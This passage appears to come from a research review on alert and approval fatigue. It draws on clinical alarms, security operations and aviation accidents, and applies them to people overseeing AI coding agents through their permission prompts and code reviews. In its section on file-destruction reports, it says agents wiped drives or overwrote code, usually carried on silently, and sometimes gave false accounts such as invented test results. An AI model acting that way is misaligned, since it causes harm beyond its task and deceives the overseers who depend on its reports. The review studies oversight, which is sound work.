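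Of each 100 kidney alerts, the doctors accepted 22 and wrongly overrode about 69. Even if every acceptance was correct, these figures mean they responded properly to at most about 24% of the kidney alerts that mattered. For allergy alerts, the maximum was about 78%. So a 97% approval rate in a coding tool's log doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful, and someone has to examine a sample of the approved commands to find out.

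Missed warnings had consequences. In the five studies in the review that looked for harm, adverse drug effects were more common after inappropriate overrides.

### Too many alerts, or the same alert too often

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One is overload, which useless alerts make worse because clinicians have to sort through them. The other is desensitization, which is much the same as habituation.

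As with approval prompts, the distinction matters because the two problems may need different remedies. Removing uninformative alerts should help clinicians who are overloaded, while retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help those who are desensitized.

The researchers used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts between January 2010 and June 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts, so the reminders give the clearer results.

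Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw in a year or with the number of visits.

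Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a source of overload because they tell the clinician little that is new. To test for desensitization, they tracked six newly introduced reminders. Only one showed the expected early peak and decline. It recommended flu vaccination for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

If the same holds for AI agents, giving a developer fewer tickets would help less than having the agents stop asking about things she has already settled. But low acceptance may partly cause the repeats. When a clinician ignores a vaccine reminder, the patient remains unvaccinated, so the reminder appears again at the next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more repeats, even if repetition didn't make them less likely to accept.

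The test also doesn't rule out habituation. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to the format before any new reminder appeared in it. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue that this happens with notifications and security warnings. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. A yearly count of visits also can't show whether a clinician was rushed on a particular afternoon.

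The study of the New York records did not check whether the overrides were appropriate, so it measured clinicians' willingness to follow alerts, not the quality of their judgement. A clinician who gets extra reminders of little value should accept a smaller share of reminders.

Timing also affects whether people accept alerts. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* often dismissed alerts that appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. They didn't object to alerts in general. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so that doctors wouldn't have to keep thinking about them.

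### Bedside alarms

Intensive care monitors sound an alarm whenever a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a limit, unlike drug alerts, which appear when a doctor acts. In *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU*, Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues (2023) counted 600,452 monitor alarms in 31 days at a 27-bed Australian unit, or about 41 per hour for each occupied bed. Staff acted on 5% of them. At these rates, a nurse looking after one patient for 12 hours would hear about 490 monitor alarms and act on roughly 24. With ventilators included, a new alarm started at each bed every 69 seconds on average.

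An August 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72% to 99% of alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in recent evidence reviews. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* estimates that less than 23% of alarms need action.

Part of the variation comes from definitions. An international standard for medical equipment defines an alarm as *actionable* if staff are expected to intervene within a set time to prevent or counteract a patient's deterioration. A correct alarm may not be actionable, as when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research that found 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, close to the Australian rate, and classed 71% of them as valid and 15% as false. Better sensors would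 do little to reduce alarms that are accurate but not useful to the nurse.

The Australian figure has another problem. Tronstad and colleagues counted an alarm as actionable only if staff acted on it, so any important alarm that a nurse missed was counted as not actionable. A company would make the same mistake if it estimated the share of useless approval prompts by counting approvals, and careless approvals would inflate its estimate.

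Staff seem to miss or silence some alarms that matter. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. Some nurses ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled a patient's decline, and some hospitals switched alarms off. Several studies also reported poorer decisions by clinicians who dealt with noisy data and frequent false alarms. These findings come closer to measuring judgement than alarm counts do, though the clinicians with the noisiest devices may have differed from the others in other ways.

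### Security teams and very rare attacks

Analysts in a company's security operations centre review alerts from software that looks for signs of an attack. Their work is probably the closest existing equivalent of reviewing the actions of AI agents, because many alerts concern commands, logins and files, and usually nothing is wrong.

Estimates of how many alerts security teams receive differ by orders of magnitude. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), a paper on the economics of using language models in security, notes that there is no standard benchmark. It cites figures from a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day and puts the median organization at roughly 100. A survey by the security company Vectra AI, described in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026), gives an average of 2,992. A few very large organizations can raise an average without moving the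 median, and a security company may well survey organizations that are larger than most.

The share of alerts that analysts never look at is just as uncertain:

- 28% on average, in Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a survey of 250 security professionals
- nearly half in many organizations, according to Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*
- 63% in the Vectra survey of 1,450 people

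Prophet Security and Vectra sell products to security teams, and the SANS Institute, which published Fuchs's paper, discloses that a security company sponsored it. All three companies have a commercial reason to show that human teams can't keep up. The surveys also record what people say they ignore, which may differ from what they actually ignore.

Teams are unlikely to read every alert, though. According to Fuchs's paper, a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. In the Prophet survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later turned out to matter. Such misses could still be rare. An organization that receives 100 alerts a day and ignores 28% of them ignores about 10,000 a year, so missing one important alert in a year would mean a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 ignored alerts.

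Real attacks may be about that rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a May 2026 survey of research, cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst there who read 50 alerts a day would see a genuine one about every 200 working days. When attacks are this rare, screening software also produces mostly false alarms. The second model in the earlier example flagged 90% of dangerous requests and 10% of harmless ones. At one attack per 10,000 alerts, only about 1 in 1,100 of its flags would be genuine. To make half of its flags genuine, it could flag no more than about 1 in 11,000 harmless alerts.

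The same survey says a security operation has alert fatigue when false positives or other measures pass limits that each site sets. By that definition, a team could have alert fatigue even if its analysts caught every attack, and a tired team with few false alarms might not have it. None of this section's figures on security teams measures the share of attacks that analysts caught. Some attackers have sent login requests to an employee's phone over and over until the employee approved one, which suggests they expect repeated prompts to wear people down.

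### Two accidents

Investigators of a major accident can reconstruct what people did almost second by second, which surveys and alarm counts don't allow. On 16 August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed just after takeoff from Detroit, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988), the probable cause was the crew's failure to use the taxi checklist, whose first item is to confirm that the flaps and slats are in position.

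The first officer normally extended the flaps soon after the plane began to taxi. That evening, at about that time, he had to listen to a new airport bulletin and write it down. Controllers had changed the runway, so he then had to check whether the plane was light enough for the new, shorter one. The captain missed a turn, and a controller gave them a new route. By the time they had dealt with all this, the plane was well past the point where crews usually finished the checklist. The investigators believe the two pilots thought they had completed it.

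The theory of memory for goals would predict this error on the taxi checklist. Other checklists had definite cues, such as the closing of the cabin door, the start of the last engine or the line before the runway. But crews could run the taxi checklist at any time after the plane began to move, so once the usual moment had passed, nothing in view reminded them of it.

The pilots did get one clue. The automatic throttle wouldn't engage at first because they had not set a control on the same checklist. They corrected the setting during the takeoff run and carried on. An overseer who fixes an odd error message without asking what caused it does much the same.

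A takeoff warning should still have sounded. According to *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the crew had entered the correct flap setting in the plane's computer, and the warning system compares that setting with the position of the flap lever. But the system had no electrical power. Investigators never established why, and couldn't rule out that someone had cut the power to stop a nuisance alarm, though the cockpit recording contained no such alarm. The first officer had spent about two seconds checking the circuit breakers before the engines started.

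The pilots never formally began the checklist, so calling it interrupted is a little misleading. The NTSB also criticised their habits. The captain had left it to the first officer to start the checklists, so nobody backed up the first officer when he became busy. The distractions were ordinary, and colleagues thought highly of both men.

A single case like this shows that experienced people can forget a vital check after routine distractions, feel sure they have done it, and lose the automatic safeguard on the same flight. It can't establish how often this happens, because nobody recorded the thousands of flights on which crews had similar distractions and still ran the checklist. It also can't show that the crew would have remembered the flaps on a quieter evening. The NTSB could not determine conclusively why the first officer didn't lower them.

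The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is the standard example of too many alarms. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The company that designed the control room had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

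Before the accident, operators couldn't treat a lit alarm as a sign of trouble because dozens were lit on a normal day. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.

Still, a quieter control room might not have saved the reactor. The operators believed the valve had closed because they relied on an indicator light, which showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They had learned to worry about too much water in one part of the system, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. With fewer alarms, they would still have had the same misleading light and the same worry about water levels. The Commission also blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to pass on lessons from earlier incidents. The alarm flood made the operators' mistake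 harder to discover, but the record doesn't show how much harder.

The light is as relevant to AI agents as the alarms are. If an agent's status screen marks a backup as finished as soon as the agent issues the command, a developer may approve deleting the original data before any backup exists.

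## Logs, observation and surveys of people who work with AI agents

Companies that make AI agents can log every approval prompt, every answer and every minute that an agent spends waiting. This gives them far more data than the observers on the Sydney wards could collect by hand, but no equivalent of the patient charts that showed which doses were wrong. Surveys and workplace observation help show how people organise the work and how it feels to do it.

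### Offices before AI agents

Office workers switched tasks every few minutes long before they had AI agents to supervise. For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris shadowed 24 analysts, software developers and managers and timed their activities. The workers spent about 11 minutes on one project before switching to another, and 57% of the projects were interrupted.

The much-quoted "23 minutes" also comes from this research. In the 2005 paper, people who returned to interrupted work on the same day did so after about 25 minutes on average. That time includes the interruption itself and usually a couple of other tasks. Mark gave the figure as 23 minutes and 15 seconds in a 2006 interview with the *Gallup Management Journal*, and writers have since misreported it as the time people need to regain their concentration. The delay once they returned was probably much shorter,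 since people in the experiments on interrupted writing needed 10 to 15 seconds to get back to full speed.

Microsoft reported in 2025 that, among the fifth of its office software users who received the most messages, a meeting, email or message arrived about every two minutes during working hours, or 275 times a day. The figure counts every arrival as an interruption, including messages that people ignored. It can't be multiplied by 23 minutes per interruption to estimate lost time, because the result would be 105 hours a day.

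### Agents that spend most of their time waiting

Anthropic's employees are among the heaviest users of AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) draws on company records, surveys and 17 interviews to describe how their work had changed. By August 2026, interactive agents were working about six hours for every hour that employees worked. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the sessions nevertheless spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person. Its title quotes an employee describing what it is like to manage the agents.

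A company that wants more output may see this waiting as waste, though Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The figure is an even weaker measure of oversight, because careful review also makes agents wait. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that agents write code 3.5 to 10 times as fast as people read it. If a developer read every line while a single agent waited for her, the agent would be idle 78% to 91% of the time. It could be idle for just as long if she were away from her desk or had five other sessions to deal with first. Idle time is therefore evidence that attention is scarce, but not that anyone's judgement has got worse.

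Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their interactive agents produce, at 250 words a minute.

| Employees | Hours of reading per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Sales | 35 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, as Hochstein notes, so engineers must leave most of the agents' output unread. Much of it is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to see. But an engineer who reads a tenth of it has to pick out the part that matters, and the agents give her little help. One engineer compared the agents to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, she has to switch to a session and read the request to find out whether it could have waited.

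Employees have responded by doing more *meta-work*, the study's term for building tools to monitor and coordinate agents. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Examples include an agent that sorts requests from other agents and one that reviews another agent's output. Some of these tools should reduce interruptions, but others give employees more to monitor. The figures are shares of sessions, so they don't show how much of an employee's day goes into managing agents.

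The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. One employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible". Leroy and Glomb's experiment suggests that this pressure could matter more than the number of interruptions, since people who expected to hurry back to their first task did the interrupting task less carefully. Wilmers and colleagues did not test whether the pressure made the employees' reviews less careful.

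### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but only 61% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for prompts as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

The gap between the two rates doesn't show this by itself. A plan sets the direction of a whole job, and a user may reject it just to change a detail, whereas most prompts concern routine commands that the user should approve. If 1 command in 200 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands, so users who approve 97% would be refusing more than they need to. As with overridden drug alerts, the approval rate doesn't show whether they refuse the right ones. The experiment with 1,053 hired testers is much better evidence of that. The rejected plans do at least show that users push back when a request affects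 something they care about.

The approval rate may also have risen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. The difference could come from habit, better agents or a change in which commands trigger a prompt.

Many users have stopped answering prompts for whole classes of action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a Python program to do almost anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

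These users make one decision instead of hundreds, before they know what the agent will do. Their later sessions add few or no prompts to the log, so the 97% covers only the requests that still reach a person. A company that watched only the approval rate could see it fall as more users switched off routine prompts, even though fewer people were checking anything.

An Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions suggests that experienced users let agents act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with roughly 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the share of work steps in which the user interrupts the agent rises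 from about 5% to 9%.

A person who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less, so the rise is some evidence against pure habituation. But part of it could come from the change of mode, because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The people who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who try the product a few times and give up. The log records how often users interrupted, but not whether they did so when it mattered.

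### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Before a change joins the main version of a program, a developer usually submits it as a *pull request*, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests that AI agents submitted to public projects over seven months of 2025. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these requests, for a total of 11,429 reviews, and divided the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer had at the time.

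| Measure | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of such comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The increase is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when each reviewer's earlier half is compared with their later half. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Pull requests didn't get shorter over the period, so having less to read doesn't explain the increase.

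Reviewers may have approved more because they learned that the agents' work was good, or because they stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues think the second explanation, habituation, fits best, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer with justified trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

Rising approvals and falling comments don't necessarily show that reviewers are reading agents' code less closely. Comments measure the problems a reviewer raises, and a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong will approve the change without commenting. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone kept reading with the same care.

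If reviewers always approved 70% of good changes and 5% of bad ones, the share of good changes would have had to rise from about 35% to 58% for better code alone to explain the whole increase in the table. That is a big improvement for seven months, but the companies behind all four of the main agents updated them during 2025. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent.

Comparing agents is a better test of whether reviewers' trust is justified, because justified trust should depend on which agent wrote the code. Among people who reviewed the work of more than one agent, approval rose by similar amounts (8.7 to 9.8 percentage points) for Codex, Copilot and Devin. Yet agents differ a good deal in reliability. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents, found that the odds of someone later reversing a change were half the baseline for the best agent and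 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. It also found that the agents' changes needed no more follow-up work per line than human ones, so some increase in trust was reasonable.

The increases were similar across unequal agents, which suggests that reviewers grew used to agents in general. But the comparison rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and the increases would also be similar if all three agents had improved at about the same rate.

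Yu and colleagues also compared the agents' pull requests with human ones from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' requests and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human requests had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 percentage points below approval of the agents' requests. Reviewers therefore hadn't become more lenient in general, but developers may have changed which work they gave to agents. If they handed over the easy jobs and kept the hard ones, the agents' requests would become easier to approve and the human ones harder.

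The median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the later half. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a growing backlog. An overloaded reviewer might well approve more and write less without being habituated.

### Did more mistakes get through?

If reviewers were approving bad changes, someone should later have to reverse them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) looked for this among 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer did double, but the share later reversed did not rise.

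In the study of Anthropic's staff, the number of code changes saved per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. Financial Express reports that the researchers found no significant difference between AI-written and human-written code in how much of it people later deleted, removed because of bugs or reversed.

This is evidence against the idea that oversight has collapsed. If a reviewer approved everything from an unreliable agent, many of the changes would later be reversed. But these measures describe the combined result of the agent, the automated tests and the reviewer, so improvements in the agent can hide a decline in the reviewer's performance. If 10% of an agent's changes are bad and the reviewer misses 30% of those, 3% of all submitted changes are bad and get approved. If the agent improves until only 5% are bad but the reviewer starts to miss 60% of those,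 the result is still 3%.

Even if the share of bad changes stays steady, the total number of mistakes rises with output. Suppose 1% of an engineer's changes are bad and she goes from 10 changes a week to 50. She then causes a problem every two weeks on average, instead of every ten. Reversals also count only the mistakes that someone found. An undiscovered security hole looks the same in these records as good code, and people have had less time to find faults in recent code.

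In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that reviewers did more work after firms adopted AI agents. They analysed about 300 million events, such as code submissions and calendar entries, from 718 firms up to March 2026, and compared firms that adopted agents earlier with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Agents increased the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews also took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments.

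Rubber-stamping would have produced faster reviews and fewer comments, so it can't have been the main response to agents at these firms. The extra revisions could mean that reviewers became stricter, or that the code got worse and they noticed. Chen and Stratton's results are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues because they measure different changes. When a firm adopts agents, its reviewers face more code and more problems, and they respond, but an individual reviewer may still be more lenient with her hundredth request than with her first. Employees also answer for the code they approve, which volunteers on a public project may not.

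Neither set of records shows whether people catch a smaller share of errors than they used to. To find out, researchers would have to re-examine changes from early and late in each reviewer's history without knowing which were early and which were late, much as pharmacists and physicians re-examined overridden drug alerts.

### What people say about their own work

A 2025 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that people can badly misjudge work they have just done. Sixteen experienced developers carried out 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

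That trial's estimate of speed is out of date. In a follow-up described in February 2026, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable and probably too low, partly because many developers withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It also had trouble timing people who ran several agents at once, which is a problem for anyone studying fragmented work.

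The 2025 result is still relevant to surveys because the developers misjudged how long their own tasks took, even though they were present throughout. An overseer has much less information when she estimates how many errors she missed.

Ranganathan and Ye spent eight months studying a technology company with about 200 employees and described the results in the *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. They watched people at work, followed the company's internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. Without being ordered to, employees took on tasks that had belonged to other people, sent prompts during breaks and in the evening, and kept several pieces of work going at once while agents ran in the background. Engineers also spent time checking and correcting code that colleagues had produced with AI.

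Like the developers Long and colleagues interviewed, employees opened most of the extra streams themselves. The study covers one company, and the researchers observed how people worked but did not measure how good their decisions were.

The consultancy BCG surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States and published the results in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 14% reported "brain fry", BCG's term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. They reported making 39% more major errors than other AI users. People whose work involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those who did little.

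BCG surveyed people once, so it can't tell whether overseeing AI tired them out or whether already exhausted people found AI harder to oversee. The error figure is even less certain because it compares the errors people remember and admit to. A tired, worried person may notice more of her mistakes or blame herself more for them, while a complacent reviewer would report very few. The survey is reasonable evidence that overseeing AI can be a strain, but it doesn't reliably measure how often overseers fail.

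Salerno and colleagues studied permission decisions. Between June and August 2026, they interviewed 18 people who use coding agents. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reads them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
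| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

A third of respondents admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher. One interviewee said that answering a request every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent to go faster. Another reads each request before deciding and finds it exhausting.

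Most respondents described a sensible strategy of saving their attention for risky and unexpected requests. The strategy depends on recognising those requests at a glance, but a reviewer who skims a long command may miss the part that makes it dangerous. Respondents may also be overconfident about how well they understand their agents. Of the 115, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do, but 62.6% had doubted whether an agent had really done what it claimed.

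Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The developers' behaviour also differed from their stated intentions. The survey respondents volunteered through professional contacts and online forums, so people who care about permissions were probably more likely to take part.

### When an agent destroys files

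Public complaints record harm that people noticed. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, such as wiping a drive or overwriting source code. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses in the tools. The researchers worked out a set of causes by hand, had an AI agent label the reports, and checked its labels.

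Failures of human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't include enough information for the user to make a good decision (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises everything in the script.

In most of these 105 cases, the user had turned the prompts off and so had no decision to get wrong. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts a session, which is plausible and fits what Salerno's interviewees said. If they are right, some of the harm from approval fatigue comes from people turning the prompts off, and an experiment that counts wrong answers to prompts would miss it.

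The counts don't show that turning off approval prompts makes damage more likely. Auto-approval played a part in 28% of the reports, and 25% of Claude Code sessions started without prompts in mid-2026. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different periods and the reports cover 13 tools. A proper estimate would need the number of sessions with and without prompts and the amount of work agents did in each. Reviewers also weren't the only weak point, as the AI model's own mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures of the tool's safeguards to 218.

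In 83% of the reports that mention when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately. Complaints would naturally show this pattern, because people can complain only about damage they have found. In another 8%, the affected user never noticed, and security researchers reported the problem, typically a leak of passwords or keys. The agents rarely reported the harm themselves. In 68% of the reports that describe how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results.

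## Trials of fewer, later or better-timed interruptions

Turning off approval prompts removes the interruptions but also the human check. Researchers and companies have tried less drastic remedies that change when requests arrive, how many arrive or who answers them first. Most trials measured annoyance, delay or the number of alerts, and very few measured whether people caught more mistakes.

### Waiting for a break in the work

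*If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) tested whether the moment of an interruption matters. First, 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and marked where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised short videos and searched the web for publications. During most tasks, a news item filled the screen and the student had to pick a headline for it. The item appeared between two steps, in the middle of a step or at a random moment.

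Students felt less annoyed, frustrated and pressed for time when the news came between steps. Annoyance was 56% higher at the worst moments than at the best. This is also given in the paper as a 56% reduction, but the reduction from worst to best would be 36%. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag. However, the software recorded times only to the second, so it could have missed differences as small as those in Monk's video-recorder experiments, where the lags differed by fractions of a second.

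Part of the annoyance came from the design, because the worst moment to interrupt the video task came while the clip was playing, and the news item covered the clip. In two of the three tasks, the best moment came just before the student saved the file. Altmann and Trafton's theory predicts that people tend to forget a last step like this, but Adamczyk and Bailey didn't report whether anyone forgot to save.

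Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, also counted errors. Fifty people did tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four-digit numbers or answering questions about a passage. Half had to stop in the middle of two tasks out of three to choose a title for a news summary or decide what to do with some shares. The other half did the same extra work between tasks.

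| Measure | Extra work during a task | Extra work between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per task | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Rise in anxiety over the session (scale of 20 to 80) | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Annoyance at getting the extra work (scale of 1 to 25) | 11.4 | 7.3 |

The two groups took about the same time on the main tasks. The 3% to 27% slowdown in the paper's abstract comes from comparing interrupted with uninterrupted tasks within the first group.

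People in the interrupted group made as many errors on their uninterrupted tasks as on their interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that they were holding some attention in reserve for the next interruption. If so, delaying a few alerts would do little for an overseer, who would need to be confident that no alerts will arrive while she reads.

People also did the extra work about 15% faster when it interrupted another task, though chance could explain the difference. The researchers didn't mark the answers, since the questions had no clearly right ones, so we don't know whether the faster answers were worse. That is the more important question for an approval prompt, because the prompt is the interrupting task. The browser-warning experiment by Jenkins and colleagues suggests that people would answer worse when interrupted.

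### Alerts with a time limit

Some alerts can't wait until the user is free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani (2005), in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, studied a compromise called *bounded deferral*. If the user is busy when an alert arrives, the system holds it until she is free, up to a fixed limit. With a four-minute limit, an alert that arrives at the start of a ten-minute review appears after four minutes, while she is still working.

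The benefit of deferring alerts depends on how long people stay busy. The researchers used logs from 113 colleagues who had written their own rules for when they counted as busy, for example when someone was talking near their computer. Over three working days, the average busy spell lasted 43 seconds. The researchers then took a week of email from two people and calculated what would have happened if alerts had been held until the person was free, for up to four minutes. Alerts at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. Nobody in the study received deferred alerts, so it did not test whether deferral helps people work better.

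In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey (2010) tested software that guessed from computer activity when a user had finished a step. Sixteen students worked on a programming or diagram task for about two hours and received 16 notifications each. The software either delivered these immediately or held them until the next break it detected. Holding them reduced frustration by 20% and response time by 25%, with an average delay of about 90 seconds. These improvements occurred even though the software detected only 59% of the breaks in programming and 52% of those in diagram editing. Students wanted news relevant to their task while they were still working on it, and general news later.

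Approval prompts suit deferral in one way, because the agent does nothing until somebody answers. Deferral leaves the agent idle, though, and a developer who finishes a review may find three questions waiting instead of one. An alert about something already under way, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, shouldn't be deferred, so a system that defers alerts has to distinguish such alerts from approval prompts.

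### Batches and silence

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to get phone notifications as usual, in batches at set times, or not at all. In daily diaries, people who received three batches a day reported feeling more attentive, more productive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than people who received notifications as usual. People who received none reported few of these benefits and more anxiety and fear of missing out.

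The gains in attention and productivity are based on participants' own ratings. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a summary of the trial, reports that the researchers collected no objective measures of learning.

In another randomised trial of 205 young adults, *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), switching off notifications for a week did not reduce how long participants spent on their phones or how often they checked them, according to software that logged their use. A developer who mutes her agents might also keep checking them, especially if she has the "background vigilance" that Osmani described.

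Agents' completion notices could arrive in batches with little harm, since the work is already done. Batching approval requests would cause long delays. With batches four hours apart, an agent that stopped for permission would wait two hours on average.

### Vests and quieter wards

Hospitals have tried to protect nurses from interruptions by marking them as unavailable. *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention* (2017), by Westbrook and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on eight wards of an Australian hospital. On four wards, nurses wore a vest while giving medicines, and the hospital added education and reminders. The other four wards carried on as before. Interruptions unrelated to the medicines fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses on the vest wards. Nurses complained that the vests were hot and cumbersome, and fewer than half of those surveyed wanted them to become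 hospital policy.

The trial's main outcome was interruptions, so it can't show that patients were safer. Any gain in safety was probably small. Westbrook's earlier study associated each interruption with 12.7% more clinical errors. Even if interruptions caused that whole increase, 16 fewer interruptions per 100 doses would reduce errors by only about 2%, far too little to detect on eight wards. This may partly explain why reviews of such measures have found so little benefit.

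Other projects have reduced the number of alarms instead. Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor alarm fatigue*, describe a unit at the Johns Hopkins Hospital where nurses learned to adjust monitor limits to each patient. Critical alarms fell by 43%. The project compared the same unit before and after the change, so other changes may have contributed. The alarm count doesn't show whether nurses responded better to the remaining alarms, or whether a wider limit silenced an important one.

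### Fewer prompts from AI agents

*Sandboxing* means running an agent's commands in an isolated space, where the operating system limits which files they can change and which network addresses they can reach. Commands within these limits run without a prompt, and the user is notified only when a command tries to go outside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this feature in Claude Code, and the company says it reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use.

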